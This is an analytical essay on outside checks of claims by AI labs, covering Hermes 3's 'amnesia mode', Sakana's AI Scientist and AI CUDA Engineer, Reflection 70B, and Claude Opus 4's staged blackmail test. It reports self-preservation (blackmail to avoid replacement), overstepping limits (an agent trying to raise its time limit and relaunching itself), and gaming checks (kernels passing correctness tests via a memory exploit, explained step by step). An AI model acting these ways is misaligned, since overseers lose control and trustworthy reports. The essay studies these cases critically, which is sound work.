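Nous Research started in 2023 as a volunteer project and had raised $5.2 million by early 2024. It could not afford to train a large model from scratch, so it fine-tuned existing ones, training them further on a smaller set of examples. In August 2024 it released Hermes 3, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1, in sizes of 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters.

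Most chatbots receive a system prompt, which comes before the user's first message and tells the model how to behave. When Nous left the system prompt blank and asked the largest Hermes 3 "Who are you?", the model replied as a frightened person who had lost their memory. Between asterisks, it described looking around in confusion and putting its hands to its head. When Nous asked what it could see, it described an unfamiliar room and begged for help. Nous called this behaviour "Amnesia Mode" and published the prompt and the conversation.

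VentureBeat reported the release as "a shocking existential crisis". It quoted Nous as saying that the smaller models had the same data and overall training recipe, so the behaviour pointed to "some threshold past 70B" and was "an emergence of scale". If, as this suggests, some behaviours appear only once a model is large enough, a developer could test a small model's safety thoroughly and get no warning of what the larger one would do.

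Nous Research has since removed that wording from its page. According to a note there, an earlier version described amnesia mode as unique to the 405-billion-parameter model, but users have since reproduced it in the smaller models, less often as model size decreases. Nous also changed its description of what the model does from "spiral into deep existential crises" to "collapse into role-playing and amnesiac".

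The phrase isn't in *Hermes 3 Technical Report* either. In it, Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang (2024) attribute the effect to how closely Hermes 3 follows its system prompt. They trained it to adopt whatever role the prompt describes, so an empty prompt does not always produce the usual helpful assistant. They add that this sensitivity is strongest in the largest model. Role-play made up 6.1% of the training data, about 24 million tokens (words or parts of words), and stage directions between asterisks are common in online role-play.

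Jeffrey Quesnelle, a co-founder of Nous, gave a similar explanation on a podcast, transcribed in *Weird emergent properties on Llama 3 405B*. The team had asked the model to step out of character and explain itself. It answered that, without a system prompt, it had assumed it was supposed to be a character who knew nothing. This is weak evidence, because a model can produce a plausible but false explanation of its behaviour. Quesnelle was also inconsistent about the smaller models, saying first that they "didn't do this as much" and then that they didn't do it at all.

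If amnesia mode needs a certain model size, smaller models should never show it. If it comes from role-play in the training data, all three models should show it sometimes, because they learned from the same examples. The users' finding supports the role-play explanation and rules out a sharp threshold at 70 billion parameters. Size may still affect how often amnesia mode happens, but Nous gave no rates. It also trained the largest model differently, with half the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) and 128 examples at a time instead of 48.

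Nous could have found out more by training the smallest model again without the role-play examples and comparing how often each version produced claims of memory loss. The original run for that model took only 147 GPU-hours, which would probably have cost a few hundred dollars to rent.

It is unclear which conversation came first. Nous's page presents one transcript as the first response its team received, but Quesnelle read out a different one on the podcast and called it the first. The technical report includes a version close to Quesnelle's, with a slightly different question. Similar answers to different wordings suggest the behaviour was common in the largest model, but they don't show how common.

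### The AI Scientist and the time limit

Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up, announced its AI Scientist on 13 August 2024. The system uses other companies' language models to generate research ideas in machine learning, write and run code for experiments, write a paper on the results and review it. Sakana released the code and put the cost at about $15 a paper.

*The AI Scientist* (2024) listed several problems in a section on safety. In one run, the system added code that relaunched itself, and processes multiplied until a person had to intervene. In another, it saved a copy of its work at every step and filled almost a terabyte of storage. When some experiments ran past their time limit, it tried to extend the limit instead of making the code faster. Sakana had done very little to isolate the system from the computer it ran on, and advised other users to restrict storage and internet access.

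Ars Technica's report spread widely, with some changes in wording. In the copy on Slashdot, the system "began unexpectedly modifying its own code" to get more time. In the copy in NISO's *Sakana's AI Scientist Creates a Stir!* (2024), it was "attempting to modify its own experiment code". Some writers on AI risk took the episode as a real case of instrumental convergence, the idea that a system with almost any goal will try to gain resources and escape limits because both help it reach the goal.

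Programmers who read the released code offered a more ordinary explanation. The AI Scientist edits a file containing the experiment, and a separate program that it cannot edit runs that file. Sakana's screenshots seem to show changes to the experiment file. The released instructions did not tell the system to leave the time limit alone. They did say that a certain command would run after each change, which the system may have taken as an instruction to run the command itself. The system filled the disk by using storage wastefully.

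This explanation fits the code better than the claim that the system was trying to escape, so "attempting to modify its own experiment code" is the fairer description. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the screenshots didn't match any of the logs that Sakana released, and the time limit seems to have come from an earlier version of the code. Sakana could have settled the question by publishing the full record of those runs. Either way, the engineering problem was real, because a time limit is useless if the program under test can raise it.

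### How well the AI Scientist worked

Sakana's larger claim was that the system could carry out a whole research project without people, apart from the initial preparation. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran the system and asked it for ways to reduce the energy use of recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. They gave it a simple recommendation program, a standard set of film ratings and two starting ideas, and it produced ten more.

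| What Beel and colleagues checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Ideas that the system labelled new | 12 of 12, including several well-known methods |
| Experiments that failed because of coding errors | 5 of 12 |
| Papers with wrong or invented numbers | 4 of 7 |
| Papers with missing figures, repeated passages or unfinished sections | 4 of 7 |
| References per paper | 5 (median) |
| Cost per paper | about $6, plus about 3.5 hours of human work |

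Some of the experiments that did run were worthless. In one, the system was supposed to compare four settings but used the same one every time. It then reported an improvement that the method cannot produce. Beel and colleagues compared the papers to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline. They were still impressed that a program could produce a complete paper so cheaply, and expected later versions to fix many of the faults.

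They tested only one topic and one dataset, with a template that an undergraduate had written, so the failure rates may not apply elsewhere. But they also found that the system needed a template, and a person had to spend 15 hours writing this code for the system to modify. Because the system repeatedly failed to notice that its own experiments were broken, it is more likely to have misunderstood its instructions about the time limit than to have planned a way around them.

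The AI Scientist later performed better. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026), published in *Nature*, described a newer version that could work without a template. With the organisers' permission, the team submitted three papers the system had produced to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI, but not which ones. One paper averaged 6.33, above the usual acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it as planned. The other two scored below the threshold.

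Sakana AI announced this as the first fully AI-generated paper to pass "a rigorous human peer-review process". The *Nature* article qualifies this claim, noting that the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, against 32% at the main conference, and that the team judged none of the three papers good enough for the main conference. People also chose the most promising outputs at each stage, though they didn't edit the papers.

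The built-in reviewer also did better than in the earlier test. Beel and colleagues had given it ten human-written papers, half of which human reviewers had accepted, and it rejected nine. Lu and colleagues tested a version that combined five reviews. They measured its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers, so rejecting every paper would score 50%. On recent papers that the underlying model could not have seen in training, the reviewer scored 66%, the same as human reviewers in an earlier study.

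### Claude Opus 4 and blackmail

Anthropic was a large developer by May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The model card describes a test in which Claude worked as an assistant at a fictional company. Claude learned from emails that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs, even when told that its replacement shared its values.

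Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave Claude little choice but to resort to blackmail or accept its replacement. The company reported that Claude tended to use ethical methods, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, when it had more options. Many headlines left out the fictional setting, so readers could easily have thought that Claude had threatened a real engineer at Anthropic.

Critics called the report spin, since a model cunning enough to blackmail people also sounds powerful. Anthropic's defenders replied that business customers are unlikely to want an assistant that might blackmail their staff, and that the company publishes embarrassing mistakes outsiders would have struggled to discover. The defenders have the better argument on whether the result was real, but Anthropic could still have benefited from the publicity.

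In a June 2025 follow-up, Anthropic and outside researchers tested 16 models from several developers in similar scenarios and published the code. Models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and others also resorted to blackmail, some about as often as Claude. That undermines the idea that Anthropic had invented or exaggerated a frightening trait to sell its own product. The similar behaviour of such different models also suggests that the scenario caused much of it.

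Other critics questioned the methods. In July 2025, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute compared work on AI "scheming" with studies of ape language in the 1970s, when scientists relied too much on striking anecdotes and too little on controls. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collected 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour. It mostly left out "highly staged" tests of whether a model would threaten or blackmail someone, in favour of cases that had surprised researchers working on something else. Cong Lu and Jeff Clune, who co-wrote it, had also worked on the AI Scientist.

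Their rule makes sense for a collection of surprises, but staged tests have an advantage as evidence. Anthropic could run its scenario many times, count the results and change one detail to see what difference it made. Sakana and Nous found their cases by accident, not through tests designed to elicit the behaviour, but neither company reported how often it occurred.

### What outsiders could check

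| | Exact input | What outsiders could run | Record of attempts | Test of another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | published with the samples | a small version at once, the full model after nine months | unselected samples | partners measured how convincing the text was |
| Hermes 3 | published | all three sizes | no rates | users found the behaviour in smaller models |
| AI Scientist | not published for the runs in question | the code, with other companies' models | screenshots, but no matching logs | readers examined the code |
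| Claude Opus 4 | scenario described, code for similar tests a month later | the model, through an API | 84% of runs | researchers tried other developers' models |

Hermes 3 was the easiest case to check because anyone with access to the models could leave the system prompt empty and enter a three-word prompt. Users who did so corrected Nous's main claim. Sakana published more software than Nous, but outsiders could not use it to explain particular runs without the logs. Anthropic kept its weights private, but the code for the later study let outsiders try the same kind of scenario on any model they could access.

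None of the four reports included everything an outsider would need to check it. A company could supply the exact prompt, the full log and the number of attempts with almost no effort and without revealing its weights or training methods.

### Whether small labs are doubted more

In these four cases, small labs did not face more doubt than large ones. VentureBeat repeated Nous's explanation without questioning it. According to Beel and colleagues, the most enthusiastic online reviewers of the AI Scientist relied on Sakana's own information. The system had more than 100 academic citations before anyone published a thorough independent test. Anthropic, the largest of the developers at the time of its report, was accused of spin most often.

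OpenAI was small in 2019 and critics accused it of seeking publicity, but they mostly accepted its results. Zhang wrote that its reputation "ensures that no one will question this particular result", even without access to the weights, and warned that less honest developers might exploit the same trust. OpenAI had earned that reputation by publishing work that people could check. A new lab has no such reputation, which should count against its claims, but there is little sign that this happened with Nous or Sakana.

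Small labs seem to get less attention. Anthropic's test made headlines around the world, while The Decoder's *Nous Research's new Hermes 3 AI models promise high controllability* covered the release of Hermes 3 without mentioning amnesia mode. Four cases can't establish a general rule, especially since all four were famous enough to leave a record. Most of the reports that nobody noticed probably came from small labs.

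Outsiders were much quicker to test Sakana's next big announcement, the AI CUDA Engineer, because it came with speed measurements they could repeat. Beel and colleagues chose to evaluate the AI Scientist over similar tools because of its bold promises and the attention it had received. A lab that made more modest promises and drew less attention might never have had an independent evaluation, even with the same failure rate.

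## Performance claims and what outside tests found, 2024 to 2025

A score on a named test is easier to check than a report of strange behaviour, if outsiders can run the model. Between September 2024 and December 2025, five small companies announced results that much richer developers had not achieved. Outsiders showed within a few days that two of the announcements were wrong, and took seven weeks to confirm part of a third. Hardly anyone tested the fourth, and the fifth cited benchmark tasks that do not exist.

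### Reflection 70B

HyperWrite, formerly OthersideAI, sold an AI writing assistant and had raised $2.8 million in its latest disclosed funding round. It wasn't trying to build AGI, but in September 2024 it claimed that a clever method had let it outperform larger models, a claim any small lab would like to make.

On 5 September its chief executive, Matt Shumer, announced Reflection 70B, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. He called it "the world's top open-source model" (VentureBeat, 2024) and said it could also compete with the best closed models. He credited "reflection tuning", which trains a model to draft an answer, check it for errors and correct them before replying. Researchers had tried similar ideas, with much smaller gains. The model has no connection with Reflection AI, a neolab that former DeepMind researchers founded in 2024.

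The training data came from Glaive, a start-up that generates synthetic examples. Shumer wrote that Glaive was "the reason this worked so well". He revealed only later that he had invested in Glaive, describing the amount as small.

The first reports relied on Shumer's word. VentureBeat wrote that the model had been "rigorously tested", and by the next day it was the top trending model on Hugging Face, the site where developers share models. The Decoder's *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised performance* (2024) was more careful. Its original article of 6 September said it was unlikely but possible that a small start-up had found a method the big labs had missed.

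Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tested Reflection three times. On 7 September it reported that the downloadable version did worse than Llama 3.1 70B, the model Shumer had started from. It also gave other models the system prompt that was supposed to produce the improvement, and found no effect. Shumer replied that the upload had gone wrong and mixed the weights of several models, and that the version on his company's own system worked properly.

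Shumer then gave Artificial Analysis access to that version through a private API. The second round of tests, reported on 9 September, produced much better scores, though they still fell short of the original claims. Artificial Analysis said it could not confirm which model it had tested. Meanwhile, new weights had appeared on Hugging Face, and these did significantly worse than the private API. In *Third party evaluation on this so-called "LLM"*, the Hugging Face user Enigrand reposted a statement in which Artificial Analysis asked why Shumer would publish a different version from the one it had tested, and why the better weights were still unavailable.

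Other people using the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, found signs that Anthropic's Claude was writing the answers. According to Air Street Press, a venture capital firm's newsletter, the model behind the API then seemed to change from Claude to two versions of GPT-4o and finally to a Llama model. OpenRouter withdrew access. In Air Street Press's opinion, this looked like genuine fraud.

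On 10 September, Shumer said he was investigating. Tom's Guide's *The Reflection 70B model held huge promise for AI* reported that Glaive's founder, Sahil Chaudhary, had been unable to reproduce the scores either.

### The post-mortem

Chaudhary published his account in early October, along with weights, training data and evaluation code. He said a bug in the benchmarking code had mishandled responses from an external API, which inflated some scores, particularly on the two mathematics tests.

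| Benchmark | What it tests | Announced | After the post-mortem |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 89.9% | 90.94% |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| HumanEval | short programming problems | 91% | 89.02% |
| MATH | competition mathematics | 79.7% | 70.8% |
| GSM8K | school word problems | 99.2% | 95.22% |
| IFEval | following precise instructions | 90.13% | 87.63% |

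The bug is a reasonable explanation for the mathematics scores, but it can't explain Artificial Analysis's results, because Artificial Analysis ran its own tests. A bad upload could explain the first of those results, but not the third, in which the replacement weights also did worse than the private API. Chaudhary admitted that he and Shumer had never checked whether people could download and run the model.

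He denied that the API had used Claude, and said that it ran on Glaive's computers, where Shumer had no access to the code. He did reproduce some of the answers in which the model seemed to identify itself as Claude. Such answers are weak evidence on their own, because a model can pick up another chatbot's name from its training data, and Glaive's data contained many copies of the phrase "as an AI language model". Training data does not as easily explain why the API appeared to switch between several companies' models.

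The October release also could not establish what had happened in September. A Reddit user pointed out that Chaudhary had had a month to train a new model that matched his story. No evidence shows that he did, but the files could not rule it out.

Shumer conceded that Reflection had not achieved the original scores, and apologised. The launch looks careless even on the most generous reading, because he and Chaudhary announced the model as world-leading without first testing the version they released.

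### Proving which model answered

The company running an API can pass questions to a rival's model without telling the user, and delete any words from the reply that would reveal this. Good answers therefore show only that the API is using some good model, which was all Artificial Analysis could conclude from its second round of tests.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a way to close this gap. FlashProve, which the company released as open-source code in November 2026, attaches a cryptographic proof to a model's reply. The proof shows that a particular set of weights produced the reply but reveals nothing about those weights, so a lab could use FlashProve and still keep its model private.

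The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint calculated from the exact weights. It cannot later switch to other weights without failing the check. After answering a request, it repeats the model's calculation in whole numbers and records the intermediate results. Ordinary inference isn't exact enough for this because its results can change with the software, the number of requests the chip handles together and the order of additions (Solberg, 2026, *Sable*).

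The user's computer then has to check billions of steps without repeating them. FlashProve encodes the record of the calculation as polynomials, and the checker tests them at random points. Suppose the correct calculation corresponds to one polynomial of degree one million and a false one to another. The two can agree at no more than a million points. FlashProve does its arithmetic in a system of about 1.8 × 10^19 numbers, so the chance that a single random point would miss the difference is at most about 1 in 18 trillion. The real protocol has many more parts, but it relies on this kind of check.

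Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weights model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. On one Nvidia H100 chip, FlashProve proved about 110 tokens a second while handling 24 requests together. Only one earlier system had produced a proof for this model, and it took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026). A user can check a proof in about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor.

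FlashProve still takes far too much computation for everyday use. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it uses about 72 times the chip time of running the model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load Anthropic tried. It proves a single request at only 17 tokens a second, and *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) gives the limit per request as 1,024 tokens. Many reasoning models write more than that before they answer one hard benchmark question. An evaluator could more easily require proofs for a random sample of short replies.

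The default setting also proves less than the name suggests. According to Solberg, it checks only one token, the one the model gives the highest probability of coming next. An optional setting checks every token in the reply, but less strictly. FlashProve does not check sampling, the random choice among likely words that most chatbots use. Its proof also still passes if a provider cuts a reply short. Solberg built a competing system, Sable, which covers all of this for replies of up to 16,384 tokens. But Sable's proofs are much larger and gradually leak information about the weights, so it suits only models that are already public.

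Anthropic calls FlashProve intermediate progress and does not promise that its paper, formal proofs and running code all describe the same system. A mature version would have answered the main question about Reflection. Shumer's company did not have Claude's weights, so it could not have produced a valid proof for an answer that Claude wrote. Artificial Analysis could also have asked for evidence that the weights on Hugging Face matched the ones behind the private API. A proof would not have caught the scoring bug, though, because a faulty program can mark an answer wrongly even when it came from the right model.

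### The AI CUDA Engineer

Five months later, a faulty marking program caused trouble for Sakana AI. On 20 February 2025 the company announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used other companies' language models to write faster kernels, the small programs that carry out an AI model's operations on Nvidia's chips. Most developers write AI models in PyTorch, a library of standard operations such as multiplying two matrices, and each operation runs as a kernel. Faster kernels save time and electricity whenever the model runs, but few engineers are good at writing them.

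Sakana said that its kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch (Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*). The technical paper, *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), reported that the kernels matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of 250 KernelBench benchmark tasks. The median speedup was 1.52 times on those 186 tasks and 1.34 times across all 250. Only a few kernels reached 50 times or more. Sakana's announcement, like Vicarious's "up to 90%" claim, led with the best results rather than the typical ones.

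Some of the large speedups may have been real but not very useful. One kernel multiplied by a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except along one diagonal line, about 57 times faster than the benchmark's PyTorch code. That code fills in all the zeros and multiplies by them. For a matrix 4,096 numbers wide, skipping the zeros cuts the number of multiplications by a factor of 4,096. A competent engineer could get much of the speedup by rewriting one line of the PyTorch code.

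Other large speedup claims were false. Sakana had published the kernels, so anyone with a suitable chip could time them. One user tested a kernel that Sakana listed as about 150 times faster than PyTorch and found it about three times slower. By 24 February, four days after the announcement, Sakana had admitted that its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" and could avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

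Sakana apologised and promised a revision. Before the launch, it had caught the system reusing results from an earlier PyTorch run and had thrown out the affected scores, so a 150-fold speedup should have made the team suspicious.

### How a wrong program sets a record

A kernel benchmark usually runs the PyTorch version on random numbers and stores the output. It then runs the new kernel on the same numbers and compares the two outputs. If they agree closely enough, it times both programs and divides one time by the other.

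The memory trick lets a kernel pass the comparison with PyTorch's answer without computing anything. When a program finishes with a block of a chip's memory, the contents stay there until something overwrites them. A new kernel that allocates space for its answer may get the block that still holds PyTorch's answer. If the kernel then writes nothing, the benchmark finds the correct numbers there and passes it. For example, if PyTorch takes 3 milliseconds and the empty kernel takes 0.02, the benchmark reports a speedup of 150 times.

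Badly designed tasks allow simpler tricks. If the benchmark accepts any answer within 0.00001 of the right one, and all the right answers to a task are about 0.000001, a program that always returns zero will pass. Other tasks produced nearly the same output for every set of random inputs, so a kernel could pass by returning a fixed answer. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found some kind of problem in about 40 of the KernelBench tasks.

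Sakana's method made such errors more likely to reach the top of the results. It generated kernels in batches, discarded those that failed the check, and showed the fastest of the rest to the language models as examples for the next batch. If one kernel in a thousand exploited a loophole, an archive of 17,000 "verified" kernels would contain 17 such kernels. They would also be among the fastest, so the language models would have used them as examples and Sakana would have featured them in its announcement.

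Researchers call this reward hacking. NIST, the American standards agency, describes it as a training problem in which a model settles on an unintended solution that earns a high reward. Sakana's selection of the fastest kernels had much the same effect, although it wasn't training its language models. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because a language model could write a faulty kernel by accident and the search would still keep it.

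### How much of the speedup was left

Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, told Nikkei Asia that the system had "cheated" and that preliminary results put the real gain "closer to the 10% to 100% level", according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. That would make the kernels between 1.1 and 2 times as fast as PyTorch.

The revision, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, September 2025), reports that an updated system achieved an average speedup of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks, which fell to 1.49 times when the flawed tasks were left out. It gives examples of fake speedups of 50 to 120 times and introduces a stricter benchmark that tests each kernel on several kinds of input. These figures don't directly correct the February ones, because the team used newer language models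 and reported averages instead of medians.

*EvoEngineer* (2025), an outside paper, offers a closer comparison. It retested Sakana's released kernels, then rebuilt the system with the loophole closed. Its speed figures relative to ordinary PyTorch correspond to the first 100 tasks in Sakana's original paper, which cover basic operations.

| | Sakana's original figures | Released kernels, tested again | System rebuilt without the loophole |
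|---|---|---|---|
| Median speedup, all tasks | 1.13 | 0.82 | 1.10 |
| Tasks at least as fast as PyTorch | 63 | 22 | 49 |
| Median speedup on those tasks | 1.52 | 1.66 | 2.94 |

The typical released kernel was therefore slower than PyTorch, and about two thirds of the successes disappeared. But the rebuilt system recovered most of them and, on the tasks where it succeeded, did better than Sakana had reported. *EvoEngineer* presents a rival method, so its tests had no obvious bias in favor of Sakana's. The idea worked, but much less well than the announcement suggested.

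Sakana's project page now shows only the title and abstract of *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. The abstract says existing benchmarks have exploitable loopholes, but does not mention that Sakana had published a record based on them. The kernels are still useful to researchers who filter them. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) took the fastest kernel for each of 59 problems, checked whether it gamed the test, and moved to the next fastest if it did.

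### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Sapient Intelligence, a Singapore start-up, made a more surprising claim in June 2025, much of which was true. The company reported that its Hierarchical Reasoning Model scored just over 40% on ARC-AGI-1, ahead of the 34.5% it listed for OpenAI's o3-mini. The model had 27 million parameters, about 2,600 times fewer than Reflection 70B, and was trained on roughly 1,000 examples without any general training on text.

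ARC-AGI-1 consists of puzzles with grids of coloured squares. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Most of the puzzles are easy for people, but they were hard for language models for years.

Sapient attributed its success to a design loosely based on the brain. One part of the network updates slowly and is supposed to plan, while another updates quickly and works out the details. The model then improves its answer over several passes. Sapient published the code, so others could run the model and remove parts of it.

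ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published its test results in August. The model scored 32% on 100 puzzles that ARC Prize keeps from the public, which is remarkable for such a small model but below the claim. With so few puzzles, the score has a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points, so chance could explain a good part of the gap. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, the model scored only 2%.

ARC Prize then ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it matters. When the team replaced the two-speed network with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the system scored within about 5 points of the original, even though nobody had tuned the transformer. The hierarchy that gave the model its name therefore contributed little to its score.

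Revising the answer mattered far more. A single round of revision added 13 points, and the score doubled between one pass and eight. The model also needed to train on altered copies of each puzzle, which Sapient had made by rotating the grids and swapping the colours, though 300 copies per puzzle worked almost as well as 1,000.

Another test showed that most of the model's ability came from studying the particular puzzles it was about to solve. Sapient had trained it on the worked examples from the evaluation puzzles as well as on separate practice puzzles. This was not cheating, because the answers stayed hidden. When ARC Prize trained the model on the evaluation puzzles' examples alone, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% for the full training set. The model cannot attempt a new puzzle until someone has trained it on that puzzle's examples, whereas o3-mini can answer one it has never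 seen straight away. Comparing their scores was therefore misleading about how general the two systems were, even though the figures were accurate.

A few months later Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, removed the hierarchy and kept the repeated revision. The resulting Tiny Recursive Model had only 7 million parameters and scored about 45% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. This supports the ablations, since a simpler model should have done worse if the two-speed design had been essential.

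### Integral AI and Prothean Systems

In December 2025 Integral AI, a Tokyo start-up under the former Google researcher Jad Tarifi, announced what it called the first "AGI-capable model". Its three conditions for AGI were that a system teach itself new skills without prepared data or human help, do so safely, and use no more energy than a person would to learn the same thing. Integral said its model met all three, and described trials in which robots had learned new tasks.

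The announcement included the definition, a general description of the design and the account of the robots. It did not include downloadable weights or scores on a recognised benchmark, so outsiders could not run the model themselves or dispute a reported score. Few people own the robots needed to repeat the trials. The claim was also hard to test because "AGI-capable" could describe a system that is already general or one that might become general later. If the model failed a task, Integral could say that it hadn't learned that task yet.

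The energy condition, at least, is easy to check. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so it uses about 2 kilowatt-hours over 100 hours of practising a skill. One H100 chip at full load uses that much in less than three hours. Integral could have published the electricity used to learn one skill, along with a recording of the robot's attempts from first to last. Without evidence of this kind, its claim remained at the weakest level of support.

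In late 2025, Prothean Systems claimed a perfect score on ARC-AGI-2 and gave details that included the names of tasks that do not exist in the benchmark. ARC Prize publishes the task files, so a reader could discover the problem by searching them, without running a model.

### Who checked, and how quickly

| | Reflection 70B | AI CUDA Engineer | Hierarchical Reasoning Model | Integral AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
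| What outsiders could run | weights and an API | the kernels | the code | nothing |
| First important outside result | 2 days | within 4 days | about 7 weeks | none |
| Who did the checking | Artificial Analysis and API users | users with their own chips, later rival researchers | ARC Prize | hardly anyone |
| Company's response | new scores after about a month | apology within 4 days, new paper after 7 months | none needed for the main result | no correction |
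| What held up | unclear | a modest speedup | most of the score, little of the explanation | untested |

How quickly a claim was checked depended mainly on how much work the check took. A person can time a kernel in minutes, and a company that already tests models every week can add one more. ARC Prize took the longest because it had to train Sapient's model on hidden puzzles, then train many altered versions to find out why it worked. It also learned the most, since a quick test could have shown that the 40% figure was roughly right but would have left readers crediting the wrong part of the design.

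None of these companies had arranged an independent test before its announcement, and most of the people who checked the claims had no duty to do so. Some intermediaries had reasons to be enthusiastic. Hyperbolic, which rents out computing power, offered access to Reflection on the first day, and its staff praised the model before its co-founder began criticizing it. Air Street Press, which itself invests in AI companies, fairly points out that such companies also compete for attention and need to raise money.

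Larger companies' scores need checking too. When the data company Scale AI wrote new problems in the style of GSM8K, models from Microsoft's Phi series and from the French start-up Mistral did poorly on them, which suggests that they had partly learned the original test. The Gemini, GPT and Claude models showed little sign of this. The Nvidia researcher Jim Fan, apparently with Reflection in mind, said that gaming the popular benchmarks was easy enough to set as homework, and he recommended private tests and blind votes by users. A large developer's inflated score might be off by a few points, while Sakana and HyperWrite based their whole announcements on results that failed outside checks.

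HyperWrite never released the larger model that Shumer had promised for the following week, and "Reflection" became shorthand for claims too good to be true. Shumer nevertheless kept his audience, and in February 2026 his essay *Something Big Is Happening*, about how soon AI would affect people's jobs, drew tens of millions of views on X.

Sakana recovered better, raising about $135 million at a valuation of roughly $2.65 billion in November 2025, nine months after its apology. It has since announced a partnership with Nvidia, whose chips its kernels were supposed to speed up. Nvidia was already a shareholder, so the deal isn't an independent endorsement. Sakana had other research to show investors, and it had admitted the error quickly and published a better benchmark. Sapient's clearest success was scientific, because another team found its work worth simplifying. Integral had no test results,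 good or bad, to show customers or investors.

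## How the new labs set themselves apart, 2024 to 2026

Sakana and Sapient drew attention by announcing results. Between 2024 and 2026, six better-funded labs attracted attention through their famous founders and their ideas about how to build AI, usually before they had any results to announce. The forecasting company FutureSearch compares all six in *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*.

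| Lab | Founder and earlier job | Started | Stated bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection AI | Misha Laskin, Google DeepMind researcher | March 2024 | open weights, as a Western alternative to Chinese models |
| Safe Superintelligence (SSI) | Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI chief scientist | June 2024 | no product before superintelligence, AI far more capable than people |
| Thinking Machines | Mira Murati, OpenAI chief technology officer | February 2025 | models that customers can adapt |
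| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun, Meta chief AI scientist | late 2025 | models of the physical world instead of language models |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver, head of reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind | late 2025 | learning from experience instead of human data |
| Discovery Loop | Jeff Dean, Google chief scientist | August 2026 | automating research |

Most leading models begin with pre-training on text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts its parameters to reduce the error, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigned to the actual next token. After trillions of tokens, developers use reinforcement learning to make the model better at particular tasks. Thinking Machines and Reflection largely accept this method and try to offer customers something different. The other labs want to change the method or who carries it out.

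### Models to adapt and models to download

Thinking Machines argues that customers should be able to change a model instead of just writing instructions for it. When Nvidia announced a partnership with the lab, it described the lab's business as "customizable AI at scale". The lab's first product, Tinker, lets customers supply their own data and write their own training procedure, while Thinking Machines runs the training on its chips.

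Tinker uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which keeps a model's original parameters fixed and trains a small addition to them. Many of those parameters sit in large grids of numbers. Full retraining of a grid with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns would adjust 16.8 million numbers. LoRA can instead train two narrow grids, one 4,096 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,096, and add their product to the original. Together they contain 131,072 numbers, or 1/128 as many. In its own experiments, Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full retraining on small and medium-sized datasets but fell behind on very large ones. The method is therefore better suited to customizing a model for one job than to making it much more capable. Tinker at first adapted only other companies' open models, but Thinking Machines has since released its own, called Inkling.

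Reflection first built coding agents, then turned to open weights in 2025. By then, many of the best models that anyone could download came from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. A bank or government that wants to run a model on its own computers to keep its data in-house may have legal or security reasons to avoid Chinese models. Reflection planned to give the weights away, keep most of its training data and methods private, and charge large organisations that build on the models. Its first open model, Beam 1.0, came out in October 2026.

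Reflection is betting more on who supplies the model than on how it works. This position is not new, since Meta and Mistral had been releasing open weights since 2023. Reflection needs customers to care where a model comes from, but it also needs its models to be nearly as good as the Chinese ones, because customers will find it hard to refuse a better, free model on principle.

### World models

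LeCun has said that human-level AI will not be built on language models. One of his arguments is that errors accumulate. If each token has a probability *e* of making an answer permanently wrong, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. With a 0.1% chance of error per token, only 37% of 1,000-token answers would be correct. The formula holds only if the model never corrects its mistakes, but newer models often do.

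His other main argument compares the amount of data that children and language models learn from. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the eyes send the brain around two megabytes a second. That comes to roughly 10^14 bytes, about as much as all the text used to train a large language model. He concludes that people learn most of what they know about the world by watching it. But much of that visual data is repetitive, and people who are blind from birth learn to reason well, so the number of bytes can't show how much intelligence depends on sight.

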